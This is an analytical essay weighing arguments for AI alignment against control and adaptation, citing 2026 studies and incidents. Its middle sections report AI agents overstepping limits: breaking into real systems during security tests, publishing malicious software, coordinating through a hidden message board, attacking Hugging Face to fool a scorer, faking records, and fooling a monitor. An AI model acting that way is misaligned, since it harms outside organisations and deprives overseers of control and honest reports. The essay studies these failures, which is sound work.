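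Critics answer that people can learn from smaller accidents, which come before the worst one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, point out that "rogue" behaviour by AI agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern continues, societies can learn about AI takeover without suffering one, as airlines learn from near misses.

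This is more reassuring if progress is slow. Suppose near misses that reveal faults happen at random, about once a year. If ten years separate the first systems that can do visible harm from the first that can do irreversible harm, people can expect about ten warnings. If six months separate them, there is a 61 per cent chance of no warning. The irreversibility argument is therefore much stronger if recursive self-improvement is rapid, though it doesn't depend on that. Even if progress were slow, a system that hid its aims until people could no longer stop it would give no warning.

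### Acting before the evidence is in

If people can't wait for an accident before acting, they have to rely on uncertain forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such forecasts and separate "speculative" risks, such as catastrophic misalignment, from risks such as nuclear war. In a reply disputing six of their theses, the AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16 per cent, and another quarter put it above 40. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Learning whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon could also greatly change estimates of nuclear risk, just as learning whether future AI systems will behave like agents could change estimates of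 AI risk.

The Project also argues that even if the distinction were sound, it would be a bad reason to set a risk aside. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" answered that very bad scenarios seldom happen. The Project adds that the pandemic scenario still depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily in other countries. By the time anyone could prove those assumptions, it was too late to prepare.

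The Project admits that a critic could choose a different example, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. The growthers could also extrapolate from a count of cases, whereas nobody has a count of AI takeovers. A weaker form of the distinction holds, since research can settle some uncertainties and not others, but that is a reason to do the research rather than to assume the answer will be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that, because estimates of AI risk vary by orders of magnitude, a government that restricts people's freedom on the basis of those estimates is imposing a belief that reasonable people reject. This is an argument against halting AI development, but hardly one against funding alignment research, which restricts nobody.

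Narayanan and Kapoor also see little point in planning for what follows the slow transition they expect. They say it would have been futile to try to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The Project replies that people often regret leaving problems to later generations, and gives the example of bacteria that resist nearly every antibiotic because doctors prescribed the drugs too freely for decades.

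Doctors could have known in advance what to do about antibiotics, but such early preparation isn't always possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the problems that worried people. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a good subject for that research, so he now wants to slow down.

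### The fastest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly because organisations are slow to adopt it. The AI Futures Project objects that their evidence comes from the most cautious organisations, such as hospitals and courts, while the most aggressive adopters will determine how quickly the world changes. In 2025 hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study had found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without going through their institutions. The share of lawyers using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

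Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a technology has not diffused just because many people have tried it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but that figure included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. This second figure gives a much better idea of how far doctors relied on AI.

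The Project, however, thinks the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, so its argument doesn't depend on the typical doctor. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had also signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Laboratories face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models, so they could use AI to speed up AI research with little delay.

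The Project also rejects the comparison with self-driving cars. It thinks the speed of their development depended on how efficiently a system learns from data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need two decades. This comparison is slightly misleading, since teenagers have already spent about sixteen years moving around the world before their first lesson.

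METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to go public.

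In a note from September 2026, Narayanan denies that automating research tasks amounts to an intelligence explosion. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and welcomes this bottleneck because it helps them stay in control. But Narayanan says control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors, and that regulating this loop would be better than limiting computing power. That concedes a good deal to the Project, although Narayanan still thinks obstacles in the outside world would prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence.

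The argument about laboratories therefore depends on recursive self-improvement, but the argument about governments and armies does not, because a general who puts an unreliable system in charge of weapons can cause a disaster however fast or slowly AI advances. Reckless adopters are also a specific reason to work on alignment. Monitoring and access limits protect only the organisations that install them, and the most reckless are the least likely to do so, whereas a model keeps its training wherever it is used. This protection is limited, because an army with access to a model's weights can retrain it, and a system that faithfully obeys a reckless general may be perfectly intent-aligned.

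### Control without alignment

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project values control because it gains time. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps keep humanity alive long enough to find something better. But it doesn't expect control to work indefinitely, and it explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who says the threats to your computer are either the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which nothing will stop, or everyone else, whom a good password will probably stop.

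The Project compares a hostile superintelligence to the Mossad and concludes that defending against one calls for the methods of espionage as well as those of computer security. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees may be Russian spies. Ordinary security can assume that a spam filter isn't secretly helping spammers, but people could no longer assume this if a misaligned AI system ran the filter.

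The comparison with intelligence agencies supports using both alignment and control. Agencies vet their staff, but vetting misses some spies, so they also limit what each officer can see. The comparison would favour alignment over control only if developers could judge a machine's loyalties more reliably than they could limit its access, and it gives no reason to think they can.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the Project point by point because they expected the two sides to talk past each other. They have since changed their position and now say that controlling increasingly capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs new research. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing. They still think that extra money is likely to do more good if spent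 on control than on alignment, because companies have neglected existing control methods. This is a good argument for adopting those methods first, but it is less useful for deciding what to fund once companies have adopted them.

In their joint statement in Asterisk, the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control anything critical. They disagree about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 team expects other controls to fail as systems become more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory without a long process of feedback from the real world. They accept that their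 framework will have failed if someone deploys strong AGI within a decade.

The argument against relying on control holds only if the AI system is far more capable than whoever is monitoring it. Recursive self-improvement would be the quickest way to produce such a system. If progress is slow, people could use last year's AI systems to help monitor this year's, provided they have good reason to trust the older ones.

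### Defences that run on AI

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to find the weaknesses in its computer network. The system finds 100, reports 99, and withholds the one an attacker needs. The hospital fixes the 99 and feels much safer. A second system would help if its omissions were independent of the first's. If each system omits any given weakness one time in 100, both will omit it only one time in 10,000. But two copies of the same model might both withhold the same weakness.

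Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ask whether a technology favours attackers or defenders, and to invest in the defenders. The AI Futures Project replies that using AI to defend against AI fails if the defenders' AI is misaligned too. In its worst scenario, the United States and China each use AI to defend against the other, and the two systems ignore their orders and strike a deal with each other. Amodei (2026) makes the same point more hopefully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: well-directed AI is likely to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

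Barak shares Leonard Dung's hope that aligned systems could restrain misaligned ones, provided the aligned systems were much more powerful in total. He compares a misaligned superintelligence to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. It might have ruled the world with them 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. One reader objected that superintelligent systems might produce a century's worth of technology in five years, and that the aligned ones would have to find a defence against every dangerous invention. If there were ten such inventions and the defenders had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each, they would stop all ten only 60 per cent of the time. Another reader thought that AI systems would be too alike for the good ones to restrain the bad, since whatever misaligned one would probably misalign the rest. Barak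 answered that people should be able to contain misaligned systems that aligned ones completely dominate, but that he was not promising a good outcome.

Critics can reply that much defensive work doesn't require trusting the AI's motives, because an engineer can test whether a repair to the hospital's network works, whoever suggested it. That is true of the 99 weaknesses the system reported, but engineers can't test a repair for a weakness they don't know about. This argument for alignment doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and it applies wherever people rely on AI for advice they can't check. It is the hardest argument for advocates of adaptation to dismiss, because their own plans rely on AI for defence. But it supports a much weaker requirement than value alignment, since the hospital only needs a system that reports honestly on its network, whatever the system's view of liberty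 or equality.

### Questions that can wait

If AI systems accept correction, people can leave the hardest questions about values until later. Barak sees alignment as getting AI systems to comply, robustly and reasonably, with written rules, rather than making them love humanity. American laws and regulations fill hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle the contradictions. He wants AI systems to follow their rules where these are clear and otherwise to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. People would write the rules and decide when to change or break them. Barak admits that this has a drawback. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a computer's warning of an American missile attack, and the warning turned out to be false. The kind of AI system Barak wants would not have overruled its chain of command.

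In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith explains how such a system could be safe even if its motives were strange. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems alien drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would create a world with nothing in it that people value. Carlsmith responds by extending his point about people whose ideas of honesty differ slightly. An AI system might care about "schmonesty", a concept that produces honest behaviour in training but differs from honesty in unusual cases. If the system uses schmonesty only to rule out certain actions, it will be safe as long as the two concepts agree closely enough in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, but they still recognise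 most cats in new pictures. Producing the most catlike image possible would require a much more accurate concept, because any error in it would shape the result.

Carlsmith does not think this solves the problem. A system told to make as much money as possible over ten years without lying has a reason to look for ways of gaining power that involve no lying, and if there are many, it may well find one. Making its prohibitions absolute could make it too cautious to be useful. He also worries that obedience may be unnatural for a highly intelligent mind. His proposal therefore works best when the system has few opportunities to seize power, which requires some of the control that critics of alignment recommend.

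Critics can also object that postponing questions of value may change how people answer them. Großmann warned that after years of using AI, people may judge by different standards from the ones they would use now. A reader of Barak's essay also pointed out that some wishes are easier to express than others. It is much easier to tell an AI system to make you money than to tell it to make your life meaningful, so a world full of obedient systems could end up with more of what people find easy to request. This problem gets worse the longer people postpone the questions. But if progress is rapid, people may have only months to notice that a rule is bad and rewrite it. Even so, keeping systems correctable seems better than settling their values now, because it at least lets people reverse a change they come to regret.

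### How far to slow down

Defenders of alignment disagree sharply about how much delay it requires. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, so it wants development to stop. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

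Amodei wants to slow down, partly because governments act so slowly. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI can improve AI. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, like the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

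The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a 60- to 90-day wait, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Suppose each new model takes 60 days to build and work on it cannot begin until the previous model is allowed to help. Without a wait, a company could build about six models a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about five, a 60-day wait to three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. Companies could do some of the work without the newest model, so the real delay would be smaller. None of these waits would satisfy MIRI, because each ends after a fixed period whether or not researchers have solved the problem.

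Barak and Carlsmith disagree about how much to rely on AI to do alignment research. Carlsmith hopes that moderately capable systems will follow instructions safely enough to help align their successors. Barak also wants to use AI for this research, but he expects no convenient gap between the first AI system that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful agents. He would therefore reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety throughout. He adds that good solutions take time to spread. Many systems were still using MD5, a method for checking that data has not been altered, in 2020, although researchers had found weaknesses in it in 1996.

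Barak and Carlsmith both accept part of the criticism of alignment. Barak agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that models often can't tell what a request is for, and that a refusal won't stop a determined attacker. For dangerous uses, he thinks detecting the attacker matters more than refusing the request, just as a burglar may fear an alarm more than a lock. He also thinks developers can align systems without fully understanding their internals. Carlsmith doesn't think a safe system's motives must be exactly right. But he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at the idea of relying on systems cleverer than people, with strange drives, to turn down chances to take power. If people have to rely on early systems in this way, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

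Despite their differences, Amodei and Narayanan both want to regulate the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei would use the time this gains mainly to align the models. Kapoor and Narayanan think frontier development should move only as fast as standards for AI companies' internal governance allow, which would make the companies adopt the controls they have so far neglected.

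## Does the behaviour of recent models support the alignment argument?

Why AI systems misbehave now partly determines how far to slow AI development and whether to spend the extra time on alignment or on control. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. These incidents are better evidence than the hypothetical questions and simple game-playing agents that the two sides used to argue about.

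If the alignment argument is right, some models should have goals that nobody meant to give them. A model would pursue such a goal across many different tasks, seek access or resources that helped with it, and keep it when developers tried to train it away. If the critics are right, misbehaviour should consist mostly of errors confined to a single task. These errors would start with a fault in the set-up, such as an exercise with no solution, and become rarer as developers improved the training and repaired the faults.

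A persistent goal and a task-bound error can look alike from the outside. A model whose only goal was to succeed at its current task would misbehave only within tasks, but it would have that same goal in every task. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes goals of roughly this kind, including a general desire to gain capabilities that make success more likely. To tell a persistent goal from a task-bound error, researchers have to change something, such as what the model believes or whether it may give up, and see whether its behaviour changes.

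### Four break-ins during security tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The four cases involved seven runs, and a search of about 481 million of the company's transcripts found nothing else as serious.

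Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September the company had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless about the harm they might do.

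The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository while maintaining that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers later showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real at only 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. With these signs, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as without them. It abandoned the plan in every run only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

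The other cases look more like task-bound errors. One research model looked for new targets after its original target had shut down. When researchers gave it a way to quit the exercise without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In re-runs, it touched the company's system 69 per cent of the time. A notice forbidding access cut that to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

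Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to conceal what they did. Its account of Mythos 5's training also supports the critics. The company had built training exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle, but left them out of the training for the released version, which staff found more usable. It now calls the omission a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

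However, the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but does not explain why they carried on once there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. Progress since then has also been uneven. Anthropic put eight models through two kinds of simulated test. One resembled the original exercises. In the other, a model could finish the task only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

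| Claude model, older to newer | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts have mostly fallen, as the critics would predict, but severely harmful actions have not. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions far less often than Mythos 5, but somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The absolute rates deserve little weight, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models took harmful actions only when they correctly thought that at least part of the situation was fake.

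### A message board for cheating

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a few days in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a security benchmark, supposedly isolated from one another. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets have no permitted solution. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

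Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting their answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer.

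The attack was very large, but its motive was very narrow, which fits the idea of a task-bound error. As in two of Anthropic's cases, the trouble began when agents could not complete their tasks. Großmann's standard judges a system against a target fixed in advance. By that standard, this is a clearer case of misalignment than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified weakness, whereas the testers in Anthropic's cases had not said which systems were in scope.

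Other findings fit the task-bound reading less well. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 showed an interest in helping their peers or strengthening the group. Some agents ruined their own chances of success by running experiments that could benefit only others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. About 7 per cent of the records it examined contained faked entries. The faked entries it found were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer rather than people.

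An earlier repair had not solved the problem either. In early July OpenAI paused some tests, worked on a security weakness in the shared store and wiped an earlier message board. Within a day of the tests resuming, agents were leaving one another messages again. A critic can reply that OpenAI had not removed the two main causes, the impossible tasks and the shared store. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so their helpfulness towards one another may have been a habit learned in training rather than a new goal.

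The investigation could not settle this. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR also had only six days on site. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of attackers, to read most of the records and classify the agents' motives, and did not check those classifications in detail.

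### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning often uses a grader, an automated process that scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to satisfy its developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these two kinds of model apart by changing what the model believes.

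Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

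| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap, because it would break the promise more often when it believed the leaders wanted the task finished. Both versions sided with the grader, the later one far more strongly. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models generally became more likely to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders, while their preferences among other authorities changed little.

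This is the strongest evidence so far of an unintended goal that persists across tasks. Such a goal would also be hard to detect in ordinary tests, because a model pursuing a high score behaves well whenever it predicts that a grader will reward good behaviour. OpenAI reports that by the end of training focused on capabilities, some models reasoned about tests so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model had concluded it was being tested.

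Critics can point to the 9 per cent figure, since the late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Developers who reward honesty may well get it. The experiment is also weak evidence about released models, which have had safety training, and seeking a high score is not the same as seeking power. But rewarding honesty works only if the grader can recognise it. A hospital that cannot check an AI system's report on its network cannot reliably reward the system for reporting every weakness. A model that seeks high scores may also find it easier to interfere with the grader, as the agents on the message board were trying to do, than to do the work.

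Cheating during training seems to make this worse. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, its answers shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the company's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. These results give some grounds for optimism, because developers can remove this cause by fixing exercises that reward cheating. They also give grounds for pessimism, because developers must find those flaws among an enormous number of exercises, and a model that learns to cheat on flawed exercises can become willing to attack other companies.

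Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want a grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. A model of the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect that goal. In the experiment, both kinds would do what they think the grader rewards, so the results don't show whether any of these models was preserving a goal of its own.

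### How far the behaviour varies

In the tests that resembled the original exercises, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12 per cent of runs and its Mythos 5 in 82 per cent. We would not expect such a large difference between one company's models if current methods made this behaviour unavoidable, so developers can probably reduce it through training.

OpenAI's agents misbehaved too, so the problem is not limited to one company. The Decoder describes a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied models for the report. The common cause could be the training method, as defenders of alignment would expect, or all these companies may be giving agents impossible tasks and leaving gaps in their sandboxes.

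Even a rate of zero is hard to interpret. Mythos 5.1 may have made no escape attempts because it has no inclination to escape, or because it recognised a test and expected good behaviour to score well. Researchers cannot rule out the second explanation by reading what a model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity, which detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Repeating the invented-documents experiment on released models would help distinguish the two explanations.

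### Which premises gain support

The behaviour of recent models gives the most support to premise 4, that training does not reliably instil the intended goal. Agents often recognised that they were doing something their developers did not want and carried on, so the problem was not simply a failure to understand people. This supports MIRI's version of the premise more than Russell's. However, the evidence does not support MIRI's claim that developers are nowhere near being able to instil a particular goal, because extra training reduced some of the bad behaviour.

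The evidence for premise 3 is mixed. Agents with the trivial goal of passing a test collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights because these might be useful, much as instrumental convergence predicts. The premise also predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, but some on the message board accepted what they called "permadeath" to run an experiment for the others. Defenders can fairly reply that an agent does not need to survive if its copies share its goal, but then the usual argument about switching off a single machine may not apply to a large group of copies. The reply also fits the philosophers' conclusion that the premise holds only for some goals in some situations.

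The agents' behaviour gives Premise 2 a little support. Müller and Cannon argued that a system able to reason broadly should also be able to question its goals. A few agents did question what they were doing. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But most agents that raised ethical doubts carried on, so being able to ask whether an action was wrong rarely stopped them from taking it.

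The incidents leave premises 1 and 5 largely untested. None of these systems was far more capable than people in general, and the damage was reversible. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and the public repository removed Mythos 5's software within an hour. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that smaller failures will come first, although people have to notice them. Anthropic did not discover the earliest of its four cases, which happened in January, until August. A monitor it tested, designed to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claims that nothing was real. When those claims were removed, it flagged about half.

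The lack of concealment in Anthropic's cases is also weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, because these models had little to gain by hiding. Tarsney expects agents to seek power most strongly when they have a real chance of dominating the world, and no experiment has yet put a model in that position.

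## Can societies adapt as fast as AI improves?

Small failures protect a society only if people can act on them before larger ones arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time, because they think that AI will seldom get far ahead of human experts and that organisations will need decades to reorganise around it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers as soon as 2027, which would leave very little time. Researchers can now check several of the claims behind these two views.

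### Forecasting

Whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about political forecasting has held depends on its exact wording. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools. They admitted that this was imprecise because they had not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 90 per cent likely happen only 75 per cent of the time.

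The best test so far is Metaculus's series of contests between professional forecasters and bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots score 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability they gave to what happened and *p* is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and translates each into a single forecast.

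| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast where professionals correctly said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead this summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

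The prediction therefore still stands, since the bots have matched human forecasters but not beaten them. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning also implies a tie. If good forecasters are already near the limit, bots should improve quickly and then stop at about the human level. If the limit is higher, bots should keep improving. Two rounds with a gap near zero cannot show which will happen. The spring round had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. To reduce that margin to one point, Metaculus would need roughly 13 times as many questions, or about 1,300. Even then, the two sides might disagree about whether a one-point lead, the difference between forecasts of 70 and 70.7 per cent, was "meaningful".

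The questions also ranged well beyond geopolitics. In the spring, Metaculus asked about car deliveries and petrol prices. The prediction can hardly fail if the "simple automated tools" that people may use include a forecasting bot, because a team could match any bot by copying its forecasts.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a bot called laertes led two human forecasters on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, and it was the first time an AI had won. Luck plays a large part in who comes first, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. If 100 equally skilled entrants included 30 bots, bots would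 take both top places by chance about one time in eleven.

A third comparison is with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. The Institute thought the results fitted AI matching superforecasters better than AI surpassing them.

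Forecasters on those market questions also see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten that price. A system could have come close to the superforecasters just by repeating it. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, raises the same suspicion in *Not So Fast*. It cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did no worse than the market but, by its own account, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that relies on market prices still depends on the people whose bets set them.

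Bots that forecast as well as superforecasters could help societies adapt. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas a bot can answer many more questions at much lower cost. A town council could then afford the kind of early warning that only large institutions buy now. However, Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an open problem, and governments need these most. Before changing a law, a government wants to know what will happen if it does and if it doesn't. Researchers can't score both forecasts, because only one of those conditions will be met.

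### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, who competed for £1,000 bonuses, according to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

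Taken literally, the prediction is consistent with this too. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and remarked that people often donate voluntarily. A donor loses money but may be glad to have given it, so persuading her to donate is different from persuading her to give her savings to a stranger.

Their reason for the prediction has held up less well. They believed that people were already close to the limit in persuasion, and that a machine's greater speed was irrelevant to most tasks. But the AI won by presenting facts in conversation faster than any person could. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, its advantage disappeared. A defender could argue that slow typing, like limited patience, is a minor human weakness that the prediction was never meant to cover. That would save the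 prediction but make it much less reassuring, because a fast and tireless AI would still be just as persuasive to voters.

The finding also suggests a defence: making chatbots that argue about politics reply at a human pace and length. Companies could do this immediately. But a campaign running a downloaded model could ignore the limit, and many users would dislike waiting for answers. The experiments also took place in text, which deprived the canvassers of any advantage they gain from talking to people in person.

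Researchers could test the prediction more closely by giving each participant a small sum of money. She would keep it if she refused a request, and the persuader would get it if she agreed. The money wouldn't go to a good cause, so agreeing would be against her interest, and researchers could keep the stakes low enough to be ethical.

### Users and working hours

AI changes an economy only as fast as people put it to use, whatever it can do in an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each assisted hour about 25 per cent more productive.

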